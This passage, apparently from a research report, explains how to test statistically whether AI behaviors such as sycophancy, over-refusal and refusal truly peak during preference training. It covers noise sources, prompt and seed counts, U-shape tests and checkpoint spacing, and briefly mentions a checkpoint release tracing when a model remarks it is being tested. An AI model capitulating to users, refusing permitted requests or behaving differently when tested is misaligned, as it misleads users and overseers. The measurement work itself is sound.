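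Yao and colleagues tested every model in both formats to measure the effect of format. The chat template neither created nor removed deference, and for most base models it changed the median lead by less than 0.5. It had a much larger effect on some released models, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, which had leads of about 5 to 8 in the plain format and 14 to 16 in the chat format. Someone who compared the base model in plain text with the Instruct model in chat would wrongly attribute all of this difference between formats to training.

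Speaker labels can also affect the result. In the plain question format, the OLMo 2 base model gave more weight to the user's opinion than to a professor's. When Yao and colleagues added the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", it gave more weight to the professor's.

Sometimes no single format works well at every checkpoint. Huang and Cai used simple speaker labels when they found the mid-pretraining rise in Olmo 3's capitulation. They couldn't confirm it with the chat template, because early checkpoints in that format failed a comprehension test with known answers. The two formats also gave less similar results for the final Olmo 3 7B Instruct model than for most other released models.

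A setting within the format can also have a large effect. Latif and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3's optional reasoning section raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8%, with the same weights. That increase is more than twice the one they measured on AILuminate between the SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3 Instruct. A change of settings between checkpoints could easily hide a training effect of that size or be mistaken for one.

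### Checks on an apparent peak

Developers can run several useful checks using only answers they have already saved. The first is to grade the answers with a second judge and have people label a sample from before, at and after the apparent peak. Running the same judge again is a poor substitute because it can repeat the same errors. In the comparison by Latif and colleagues, each judge agreed with its own repeated labels on 95% to 99% of answers, but different judges agreed with each other on only 87% to 94%.

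The developer can then report the share of prompts with a usable answer at each checkpoint, along with the lowest and highest rates of the behavior that the missing answers allow. Missing answers can't explain a peak if its lowest possible rate is above the highest possible rates before and after it. A peak that doesn't meet this condition but appears in both the lowest and the highest rates is weaker evidence, because the missing answers may contain the behavior more often at some checkpoints than at others.

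Missing grades should be treated the same way. One of the judges in that comparison sometimes declined to grade answers on sensitive subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, and Latif and colleagues excluded those answers. If a model's answers on these subjects change during training, excluding them could alter the curve.

Researchers can test whether a peak comes from changes in which questions are counted by measuring the behavior on a fixed set of questions. For sycophancy, this means recalculating the flip rate using only the questions that the model answers correctly at every checkpoint. If the peak disappears, the changing set of questions is a likely cause, although the fixed set may also be too easy to show a real peak.

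Other checks require running the checkpoints again. Replying to the model's answer with a neutral remark shows how often it changes its answer without pressure. Testing every checkpoint in one format, and a few early and late ones in another, shows how much the format affects the results. A continuous score, such as push and lead for sycophancy or the log-odds of refusing for over-refusal, shows whether the model keeps changing across checkpoints while the measured rate falls or stays level.

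Researchers should also check the continuous score against what the model writes. Yao and colleagues compared the most probable answer letter with the letter in the generated answer. The two letters matched at least 98.5% of the time, except in the Mistral base model and, on one dataset, the Qwen2.5 base model, which sometimes gave no letter.

How much a failed check matters depends on what the developer wants to know. If a peak disappears when people label the answers, there is probably no peak in the behavior. If it disappears only when the developer compares questions with equal leads, users would still see the model give in most often at the middle checkpoint. The developer could reasonably avoid releasing that checkpoint, but should not assume that further training made the model less open to suggestion.

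## How many prompts and runs it takes to establish a peak

A peak that passes all of these checks can still be due to chance. The choice of prompts, the randomness of the model's answers, the inconsistency of the judge and the seed of the training run all add noise to a measured rate. Using more prompts reduces the noise from the first three but not from the training seed, so a developer has to work out the number of prompts and runs separately.

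### Four sources of noise

Suppose a model shows a behavior on prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the average over all possible prompts is $p$. If a developer draws a prompt at random and samples one answer, the variance of the result is

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right].$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of prompts, and prediction noise from the model giving different answers to the same prompt. With $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the squared standard error of the measured rate is

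$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right).$$

Suppose a model refuses half of the time on 40% of harmless prompts and never refuses the rest. Its over-refusal rate is 20%, and its variance is 0.16, of which 0.06 comes from differences between prompts and 0.10 from variation among answers to the same prompt. With 300 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. Ten answers to each prompt lower it to 1.5 points, but more answers to the same 300 prompts cannot lower it below 1.4.

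Sampling randomness can change whether a model refuses a prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models at four temperatures, with five sampling seeds at each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different labels (refusal, partial answer or compliance) across temperatures and seeds. Some of that variation came from changing the temperature, but labels also varied at a fixed temperature, and more so at higher ones. The amount of noise also depends on the benchmark. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled answers from fixed DPO models with five seeds, and the standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.23 to 5.70 points across math benchmarks.

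A judge's random mistakes average out over many prompts, but they make real changes look smaller. Suppose a judge catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. A true rise from 20% to 25% becomes a measured rise from 22% to 26.3%, and the developer needs about 45% more prompts to detect it. Adding prompts does not remove systematic errors, such as a bias against long answers.

The training seed is different because it affects a model's answers to every prompt. If one run happens to produce a cautious model, testing it on a million prompts will show very precisely how cautious that model is, but not what another run would have produced. Wang notes that the usual formula for prediction noise assumes independent randomness on each question, which holds for sampled answers but not for training seeds.

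In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how seeds affect refusal. They trained 150 small models with SFT and DPO, varying the pretraining run, its data and the order of the training examples. The order alone accounted for about 19% of the variance between models in how often they failed to refuse. It had little effect on which prompts they failed on, since per-prompt failure rates correlated at 0.984 between models that differed only in order.

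### The highest of ten noisy checkpoints

With $k$ equally noisy, independent checkpoints on a flat curve, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so it falls at an inner checkpoint with probability

$$\frac{k-2}{k},$$

which is 80% for ten checkpoints. Saving more checkpoints makes an apparent peak more likely.

The highest score also tends to overestimate the true rate. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ten checkpoints all have a true over-refusal rate of 20% and each is tested on 300 new prompts, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the highest measured rate is on average about 3.6 points too high. The other nine are slightly too low on average, so when the highest score is at an inner checkpoint, it exceeds the first and last scores by an average of about 3.9 points. Someone could easily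 report this as over-refusal rising from 20% to 24% and returning to 20%.

Noise in training can also accumulate, so that each checkpoint drifts at random from the previous one. A drifting curve tends to reach its extremes near the ends, so the highest of ten checkpoints falls between the first and last less often, but still about 63% of the time.

Significance tests don't reliably rule out a false peak if the developer chooses the peak by looking at the same data. When the true rate is the same at all ten checkpoints, ordinary tests at the two-sided 5% level find both a rise to the highest inner checkpoint and a fall from it about 3% of the time. False peaks are more likely on a plateau, where the rise is real and only the fall has to occur by chance. If the true rate jumps after the first checkpoint and then stays level for the other nine, a developer who compares the highest of the eight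 checkpoints between the first and last with the last one will find a significant fall about one time in eight, compared with one time in forty for a checkpoint chosen in advance.

### Prompts for a rise and a fall

Suppose a behavior's true rate is 20% at the start of training, 25% in the middle and 20% at the end, and the developer chose the middle checkpoint in advance. To establish the peak, the developer has to detect both a five-point rise and a five-point fall.

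For two independent groups of $N$ prompts, with one answer to each, the variance of the difference between the rates is $[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]/N$. A test at the two-sided 5% level requires the measured difference to be at least 1.96 standard errors. To give the test 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting the difference), the true difference must be another 1.28 standard errors larger, or 3.24 in total. Solving for $N$ gives

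$$N = \frac{3.24^2 \times (0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}460.$$

Each checkpoint therefore needs about 1,460 independent prompts. The chance of detecting both the rise and the fall is about 83%. This is higher than 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% because both comparisons use the middle checkpoint, so if its measured rate happens to be high, both changes look larger.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the height of the peak. A peak of 30% would need about 390 prompts per checkpoint, and a peak of 22% about 8,700. The number also depends on which checkpoints the developer compares. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, points out that tests between neighboring groups have little power near a turning point, where the curve is nearly flat. If the peak is 25% and a checkpoint next to it has a rate of 24%, distinguishing the two would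 take about 39,000 prompts. A developer can establish that there is a peak without locating it exactly, by comparing the middle of the run with points well to either side.

The prompts must also be independent. Suppose the 1,460 prompts are 146 requests, each written in ten ways, and results for different wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times as large, and the set provides as much information as 265 independent prompts.

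### What reusing the prompts saves

A developer can usually manage with fewer prompts by giving every checkpoint the same ones. Prompts that the model always refuses or never refuses then cancel out of the comparison. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which the behavior appears between two checkpoints, and $c$ the share on which it disappears. The change in the rate is $b - c$, and its variance is

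$$\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}.$$

If the behavior appears on 10% of prompts and disappears on 5% between the two checkpoints, its rate rises by five points and the developer needs about 620 prompts instead of 1,460. If it appears on 5% and never disappears, the rise is the same and 200 prompts are enough. When the behavior's rate is similar at the two checkpoints, the share of prompts saved roughly equals the correlation between their results.

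Reusing the same prompts at each checkpoint helps less when the model's answers are random, because an answer can change even when the model's probabilities don't. In the earlier over-refusal example, suppose that the chance of refusal on the sensitive 40% of prompts rises from 50% to 62.5%, which raises the overall rate from 20% to 25%. With one random answer per prompt, the developer needs about 830 prompts even when reusing them. With ten answers per prompt, the developer only has to write 97 prompts, but the model has to generate 970 answers per checkpoint instead of 830.

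Comparing runs task by task and averaging over checkpoints can make differences much easier to detect. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Wang found no meaningful difference when treating the two sets of results as independent. Comparing them task by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints as well raised it to 3.5. In this comparison, the noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from the answers. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the balance between these two sources of noise might be different for refusal or sycophancy. Averaging over five checkpoints could also flatten a narrow peak.

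Reusing prompts makes the curve look smoother because every checkpoint is tested on the same easy and hard prompts, but this smoothness isn't evidence that the curve would look the same with other prompts. As Wang points out, a training curve on fixed questions doesn't show data noise. The developer has to calculate it from the differences between prompts.

### Runs needed with unlimited prompts

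Now suppose the developer has unlimited prompts, and that the change between two checkpoints varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average change over $R$ runs has a standard error of $4/\sqrt{R}$. By the same calculation as before, detecting an average change of 5 points takes

$$R = 3.24^2 \times \left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^2 \approx 6.7$$

runs, or seven. This assumes that the developer already knows the standard deviation. If it has to be estimated from the same runs, a t-test needs about nine.

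With a limited number of prompts, reused in every run, the squared standard error of the average change is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{RNK},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the change differs between prompts and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ the randomness of the answers. Suppose the developer can afford 4,500 answers per checkpoint. In the over-refusal example, putting 500 prompts to each of nine runs gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Putting 4,500 prompts to a single run gives one of just over 4, nearly all of it from the seed.

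A developer who doesn't want to assume a normal distribution can use a sign test, which counts the runs in which the rate rises. If the rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all six of six runs would move in the same direction about 3% of the time, and all five of five about 6%. The test therefore needs at least six runs to reach significance at the 5% level, and with only six, all must agree.

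### How much real runs vary

The standard deviation of 4 points was invented. Recent studies provide figures to compare it with, though most measure math or reasoning skill instead of a safety behavior.

Scores averaged over many questions vary little between training seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports results for models trained with GRPO or a variant on three seeds. Their average scores on six math benchmarks had standard deviations across seeds of 0.40 to 0.60 points. The scores used 32 answers per question, which removes most of the noise from the answers. The variant's advantage over GRPO on the same seed varied even less, from 1.9 to 2.4 points across all six comparisons.

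Scores on single benchmarks vary more between runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on five seeds and found a standard deviation of 2.27 points in GSM8K accuracy. Among the DPO variants with reported spreads, the standard deviation ranged from 0.60 to 2.41 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with new seeds and found variation roughly twice the 3.4-point margin of error of its 1,000-item benchmark. If both figures are 95% margins, the standard deviation between runs was about 3.5 points. The answers were deterministic and the items fixed, so all of this variation came from training, although it was not preference training.

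Narrow tests can vary even more. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, compared two runs of KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers labeled good or bad, with different seeds. On the 200 questions that involved four events, one run scored 35.0% and the other 41.5%. The estimated standard deviation is 4.6 points, but two runs give only a rough estimate, and some of the difference may be specific to these 200 questions. The two runs scored the same on the six-event questions, and their overall scores differed by 2.5 points. An overall score can therefore look stable while one of its parts varies a lot, which matters when looking for peaks in subsets of a test.

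These figures measure how much final scores vary across runs, but the calculation requires the variation in how much each run's score changes. If all runs start from the same SFT model, these two variations are equal for the rise from the start. For the fall between two trained checkpoints, the variation depends on how strongly scores at the two checkpoints are correlated. If the standard deviation is 2.27 points at each checkpoint, the standard deviation of the change would be 3.2 points if the scores were independent, and less if runs that score high at one checkpoint tend to score high at the other.

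*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared models before and after DPO on five seeds, using two scores for how well a model describes its own internal activations. The gains were 0.089 and 0.070, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.009, so the variation between seeds was only 11% to 13% of the change, compared with 80% in the invented example. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found gains of 9.8 to 15.2 times the standard deviation over three seeds. Both papers report improvements that the training aimed for, and a side effect such as sycophancy could be smaller or less consistent.

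Zbib and colleagues found that refusal varied little across repeated SFT runs but differed by 45 points between two nearly identical DPO runs. Those two DPO runs give an estimated standard deviation of 32 points, at which detecting an average change of 5 points would take over 400 runs. Two runs are too few to establish the standard deviation, but they show that nobody should assume it is small for refusal under DPO.

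The invented value is therefore too high for broad averages, somewhat high for DPO on a single math benchmark, and about right for a narrow test. It could be far too low for refusal. A developer can check by doing three or four training runs first, then use their spread to decide how many more are needed.

Comparing neighboring checkpoints takes less compute than repeating runs, but it is a less direct way to estimate how much results vary between runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter pretraining run. If the noise was normal and independent, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. They also trained 20 models and found that the benchmarks that varied most between neighboring checkpoints were generally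 those that varied most with the starting weights ($R^2 = 0.82$) or the order of the data ($R^2 = 0.86$). Checkpoint noise can therefore help identify which tests need the most runs. It can't replace those runs, because two kinds of noise can be strongly correlated but differ in size, and preference training may behave differently from pretraining.

A new seed does not always change the result, which is worth checking before counting runs. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 12 of 20 DPO variants ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds because of how the software ordered the data, so five such runs may count as only one.

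### Why a curved fit is not a peak

With more than three checkpoints, researchers often fit a quadratic curve,

$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma x^2,$$

and report an inverted U if $\gamma$ is negative and significant. But a negative $\gamma$ only shows that the curve bends downward, which a rise followed by a plateau also does. The table gives made-up refusal rates that never fall, along with the best-fitting quadratic.

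| Step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (%) | 10 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Quadratic fit (%) | 11.0 | 20.5 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 32.0 | 30.1 |

The quadratic term is significant ($p \approx 0.01$), and the fitted curve peaks at about step 770 and then falls by two points. The fall comes from the early data, because a quadratic that climbs steeply and then flattens has to turn down eventually. It fits the early rise so much better than a straight line does that the small error at the end has little effect on the overall fit.

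*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalyzes a published study of 188 workers, which concluded that moderate use of AI makes workers most creative. The workers rated their use of AI on a seven-point scale. A large share gave low ratings, where creativity rose steeply with use, and under 10% gave ratings of 6 or more, where it supposedly fell. When Simonsohn removed the workers with ratings below 2, the downturn at high ratings disappeared. A peak in a training run could be false for the same reason, because behaviors often change fastest at the start and developers may save more checkpoints there.

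### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test. An inverted U has to slope upward at the lowest dose $x_l$ and downward at the highest dose $x_h$. For a quadratic, this means

$$\beta + 2\gamma x_l > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \beta + 2\gamma x_h < 0.$$

The researcher runs a one-sided test of each slope and reports an inverted U only if both are significant. The two tests don't need a correction for multiple comparisons, because a false report of a peak requires both to be significant. An equivalent method is to calculate a confidence interval for the turning point and check that it lies entirely inside the measured range. For a test at the 5% level, the interval is 90%, and Lind and Mehlum calculate it with Fieller's method for the ratio of two estimates.

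They applied it to data on income and inequality from 29 countries. Both coefficients of the quadratic were significant, with t-values of 2.77 and 2.89. The downward slope at the highest incomes had a t-value of only 1.85 ($p = 0.03$), because the turning point was close to the end of the data. The data still supported an inverted U, but less strongly than the usual method suggested.

The test still assumes the curve has the chosen form, and it takes the slope at each end from the fitted curve instead of the nearby data. In the refusal example, the fitted slope is strongly positive at step 0 and negative at step 1,000 ($p = 0.04$), so the test gives an inverted U at the 5% level even though the data never fall.

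### Two lines instead of a curve

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) avoids this assumption by fitting one straight line to the low doses and another to the high doses. There is an inverted U if the first line slopes significantly upward and the second significantly downward. Each line estimates the average slope over its part of the range, so the true curve doesn't have to be straight. The lines don't have to meet, because forcing them to would let the data on one side affect the slope on the other. In the refusal example, no second line can slope downward, wherever it starts.

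Simonsohn sets the breakpoint with a rule he calls "Robin Hood," which gives more of the data to the line with weaker evidence. In his simulations, this rule gave the test more power than the others he tried. The first version of the test could report false U-shapes about 20% of the time when one part of the range was noisier than the other. A reader, Yair Heller, found the problem, and Simonsohn fixed it with standard errors that allow the noise to vary. That correction matters for training curves because a rate near 50% is noisier than one near 5%.

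The two-lines test can also pass a curve that rises, dips, rises again and then falls, because each line measures only the average slope. With six checkpoints, each line is fitted to only about three points. A researcher could put thousands of individual answers into the regression instead, but the test would then treat answers from the same run as independent and ignore variation between seeds. It is safer to fit the two lines within each run, using the same breakpoint for every run, and then test the slopes across runs.

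*Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes how Heller found the flaw and objects to the whole approach of testing hypotheses and controlling false positives. The objection has some force here, because a developer choosing a checkpoint needs to know how far the rate falls and how uncertain that estimate is. A statistically significant fall of half a point may not matter.

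### Up, then down, with no fixed curve

Unimodal regression makes even fewer assumptions about shape. It finds the best-fitting sequence that rises to some point and never rises after that. According to *Adaptive Risk Bounds in Unimodal Regression* (2015), the method needs no tuning, and its average squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$ for $n$ data points. This guarantee helps little when there are only six checkpoints.

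*Checking unimodality using isotonic regression*, by Rueda, Ugarte and Militino, turned it into a test and used it to find when breast cancer mortality began to fall in different regions of Spain. The test compares the explanation that the rate rises to some point and then stays level with the explanation that it rises to the same point and then falls. This is the right comparison for a training run, where a plateau is what would most likely be mistaken for a peak.

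Suppose five checkpoints have rates of 20%, 26%, 24%, 25% and 18%, each measured on 1,000 separate prompts. The best rise-and-fall sequence is 20, 26, 24.5, 24.5 and 18, which averages the two rates that are out of order. The best rise to a plateau is 20 followed by four values of 23.25. The test statistic is the difference between the two sums of squared errors, divided by the variance of a single measurement:

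$$T = \frac{38.75 - 0.5}{1.8} \approx 21.$$

The rise-and-fall sequence has four distinct levels and the plateau has two, so Rueda and colleagues compare $T$ with a chi-squared distribution with $4 - 2 = 2$ degrees of freedom. The usual 5% threshold is 6.0, so the fall is far larger than the noise from prompts and answers would explain.

The test assumes that the measurements are independent, which they aren't when prompts are reused. It also assumes that the location of the peak is known, but Rueda and colleagues estimate it from the same data, which makes the evidence for a fall look stronger than it is. This effect is negligible when $T$ is 21 but could change the conclusion in a borderline case.

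Two other tests do not establish that a curve falls after it rises. The Mack-Wolfe test looks for an "umbrella", a rise followed by a fall, but the documentation for *mackWolfeTest* in the statistical package PMCMRplus gives its null hypothesis as equal effects at every dose. A significant result therefore rules out a flat line but not a rise to a plateau. Kostyshak's test measures how much smoothing the data need before the curve has at most one turn. It can reveal extra turns, but a curve that only rises also passes.

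For most preference-training experiments, two comparisons between checkpoints chosen in advance are simpler than any of these tests and require fewer assumptions. The developer measures the change from the start to the middle and from the middle to the end in every run, then tests whether the average of each change across runs differs from zero.

### Choosing the turning point in advance

These comparisons work only if noise didn't influence the choice of the middle checkpoint. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints and tests it on the same data, any noise that raised its score also counts as evidence for the peak.

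One solution is to find the peak in one set of runs and test it in another. For example, the developer could train three runs to find a likely peak, say at step 500, then train new runs and compare step 500 with the start and end in those alone. The first three runs will probably overestimate the peak's height, so there should be enough new runs to detect a smaller peak.

New prompts solve only part of the problem. If the developer chooses the highest checkpoint with half of the prompts and measures its height with the other half, the choice of prompts and the randomness of the answers no longer inflate the result. But if chance variation in a training run raised the refusal rate at step 500, the model at that step really does refuse more often, and the increase will appear on every set of prompts.

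Comparing every run at step 500 could also understate the peak or miss it, since the turning point can vary between runs. The developer can instead fix a rule in advance, such as averaging steps 400 to 600, or choosing each run's highest checkpoint with one set of prompts and measuring it with another. The second rule will still select checkpoints where a run happened to drift upward. To account for this, the developer can simulate many sets of runs that rise to a plateau with realistic noise, apply the same rule, and count how often the simulated runs show a fall as large as the one observed.

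### Scanning many behaviors

A developer with saved checkpoints and a collection of behavioral tests will naturally look for a peak in the results of every test. If the developer checks 20 independent behaviors, none of which peaks, and each check has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one false peak.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of behaviors tested, so at a level of 0.05 with 20 behaviors, each needs a p-value below 0.0025. A peak requires both a rise and a fall, so a behavior's p-value is the larger of the p-values for the two. The developer should therefore count each behavior once instead of counting its rise and fall separately. The count should also include any subsets of prompts, alternative judges or candidate turning points that the developer tried.

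*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* used this correction when comparing DPO with its variants. The correction set the significance threshold at 0.0026. ORPO, a variant that doesn't compare the model with its starting point, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO with $p = 0.013$. That would be significant if the study had tested only one variant, but it doesn't meet the corrected threshold. The paper claims that five seeds give 80% power to detect a one-point difference, which is too optimistic. With a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs of each method have 80% power only for differences of about 4 points, even without the correction.

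The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of reported findings that are false below a chosen level, here 0.05. The developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05 \times i/m$, where $i$ is its place in the order, and reports that behavior and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Only the first would be reported under Bonferroni. The first three would be reported under Benjamini-Hochberg, since their limits are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, but the fourth exceeds its limit of 0.01.

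In the example with rates of 20%, 25% and 20%, testing 20 behaviors with a strict Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 1,460 independent prompts per checkpoint to about 2,580, and from seven runs to twelve. It usually takes less work to scan all 20 in a few runs, then test the three most promising in new runs and correct only for those three. The second stage needs about 1,880 prompts per checkpoint and nine new runs, and the first runs can supply the turning point to test.

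## Checkpoint spacing and missed turning points

A behavior can rise and fall between two saved checkpoints, or peak before the first or after the last. Testing more prompts or training more runs won't reveal the peak if no checkpoint is near it. Averaging across runs can also flatten a peak when the runs peak after different amounts of preference training.

### Peaks between two checkpoints

Near its highest point, almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola. Suppose a behavior peaks at dose $x_0$, at a height $H$ above its starting level, and is back at that level at a distance $w$ on either side. Its height at dose $x$ is then

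$$H\left[1 - \left(\frac{x - x_0}{w}\right)^2\right].$$

If the developer saves a checkpoint every $h$ steps, the nearest one is at most $h/2$ away from the peak. The highest measured value therefore falls short of the true peak by at most

$$H\left(\frac{h}{2w}\right)^2,$$

provided that $h$ is no larger than $2w$. Take a peak of 10 percentage points with a half-width $w$ of 200 steps. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, the loss can reach $10 \times 0.625^2 \approx 3.9$ points, which happens when the peak is exactly midway between two checkpoints. To keep the loss below a tenth of the height, $h/(2w)$ must be below $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$, so the spacing can be at most about 126 steps.

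The table gives the loss for this peak at other spacings. The average is calculated as if the peak were equally likely to fall anywhere between two checkpoints.

| Spacing (steps) | Largest loss (points) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 126 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 4.7 |

Doubling the checkpoint spacing quadruples the largest possible underestimate of the peak's height, until the spacing reaches the peak's full width, which is 400 steps here. At wider spacings, the whole peak can fall between two checkpoints. With a spacing of 500 steps, this happens one time in five.

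Missing part of the peak's height also makes the peak harder to establish. If the developer measures 6.1 points instead of 10, detecting the rise and the fall takes roughly 2.7 times as many prompts.

The formula also works for a lopsided peak if $2w$ stands for the total width. If a behavior rises over 100 steps and falls over 300, checkpoints 250 steps apart still underestimate its peak by at most 3.9 points. The error can be larger for a peak with straight sides and a sharp corner, because it grows in proportion to the spacing rather than to its square. It can reach 6.3 points at a spacing of 250, and keeping it within a tenth of the peak's height would require a checkpoint every 40 steps. Such a corner could appear if the training data changed abruptly partway through a run.

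Nobody knows the peak's width $w$ before the experiment, so the developer has to decide how narrow a peak is worth finding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, measured sycophancy at steps 10, 250, 500 and 1,000 of their GRPO runs. A peak 400 steps wide would have affected at least one measurement if it fell before step 500, but they could have missed it if it fell between steps 500 and 1,000.

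### Turns before the first checkpoint or after the last

A behavior that peaks at step 60 and is back to normal by step 200 will look flat if the first checkpoint after the starting model is at step 250. Refusal can change this fast; it changed within ten steps when Zbib and colleagues trained Llama 3 only on refusals.

Researchers who rerun training to study its course often save more checkpoints early for this reason. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* contains 20 models from one SFT run, starting at steps 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and spaced more widely later. This spacing suits a long run but would miss any behavior that came and went in the first few hundred steps. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, released by the Hugging Face account cbai-eval-awareness to trace when the model starts to remark that it is being tested, has a model every 25 steps but covers only the first 100, so it would miss later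 changes. A developer who can't predict when a behavior will turn could combine the two schedules, saving checkpoints at steps 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100 and at even intervals after that.

A run also has to continue well past the turning point before the fall becomes visible. The curve with the 10-point peak falls only 0.6 points in the first 50 steps after the peak, and takes 141 steps to fall by half. Gold-score curves can be much flatter. The invented reinforcement-learning curve from the discussion of reward scores peaks at about 20 nats and doesn't lose a tenth of its height until about 44 nats. Someone who stopped at 30 nats would see a 2% drop and report a plateau.

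### Runs that turn at different doses

Suppose several runs have peaks of the same height and width, but their turning points $x_i$ vary with a standard deviation of $s$. The average of $(x - x_i)^2$ over the runs equals the squared distance from the mean turning point plus $s^2$. As long as the peaks overlap at the mean turning point, the averaged curve is therefore lower there by

$$H\left(\frac{s}{w}\right)^2.$$

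Suppose two runs peak at steps 400 and 600, and each peak has a height of 10 points and a half-width of 200 steps. Their average has a single peak of 7.5 points at step 500. If the runs instead peak at steps 250 and 750, the peaks don't overlap, and the average has two humps of 5 points each.

Adding runs doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the blurred curve. In plots of the separate runs, noise makes the turning points look more scattered than they are.

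Runs that peak at different steps sometimes peak together when the developer measures training another way, such as by KL divergence from the initial model. Gao and colleagues found that their larger language model had moved less far from its initial version than the smaller one after the same number of steps, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Averaging these runs by step would therefore blur the peaks more than averaging them by KL divergence.

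Averaging runs at each KL divergence can create a false peak if the runs cover different ranges. Suppose one run's refusal rate rises from 10% to 40% over 10 nats, where the run ends. Another run's rate rises from 10% to 20% by 10 nats and reaches 24% at 20 nats. The average falls from 30% at 10 nats to 24% at 20 nats, even though neither run's refusal rate falls, because only the second run reaches 20 nats. The developer should average only over the range that every run covers.

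### Spacing by steps or by distance

In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root $d$ therefore grew roughly in proportion to the steps, so equally spaced steps gave roughly equally spaced values of $d$. This is convenient because their formulas for the gold score use $d$. With a strong penalty, KL divergence leveled off instead. The next table shows an invented run of each kind.

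| Step | $d$ without penalty | KL without penalty (nats) | $d$ with penalty | KL with penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 750 | 7.5 | 56.3 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

Without the penalty, spacing checkpoints equally by steps works well, unlike spacing them equally by KL divergence. A developer who saved a model every 25 nats would have checkpoints from steps 500, 707, 866 and 1,000, but none from the first half of the run.

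With the penalty, the last three checkpoints are within 1.2 nats of one another, so they measure nearly the same dose three times. No checkpoint falls between 0 and 4.2 nats. The run's five checkpoints provide little more information about the effect of distance than three would.

RLHF software usually tracks KL divergence when it applies a penalty, so a developer can save a model each time $d$ has grown by a fixed amount. It makes sense to save models at regular step intervals too, because a model can keep changing without getting further from its starting point, and over-refusal might change along the way. DPO doesn't need an estimate of KL divergence during training, so the developer has to sample answers from a short trial run to see how $d$ grows with steps.

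The choice of axis affects which checkpoints to save, but it can't create a peak in a single run. Let $f(x)$ be the behavior at step $x$, and let $x = g(u)$, where $u$ is another measure of dose and $g$ always increases. Then

$$\frac{d}{du} f(g(u)) = f'(g(u))\, g'(u),$$

and because $g'(u)$ is positive, the behavior rises and falls at the same checkpoints on both axes. The peak keeps its height and its order among the checkpoints, while its position and width change. The two measures do have to increase together. Gao and colleagues describe the growth of KL divergence as only approximately monotonic, and if a model moves back towards its starting point for a while, a plot against KL divergence can double back on itself, with two different rates at the same distance.

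Fitted curves are less reliable. A quadratic fitted to the made-up refusal rates that rose from 10% to 31% and never fell has a false peak at about step 770. Fitting it against the square root of the step number instead moves the turning point to about step 1,470, beyond the end of the run. A peak that shifts like this when the axis is rescaled comes from the fitted formula, not from the data.

### What released models can show

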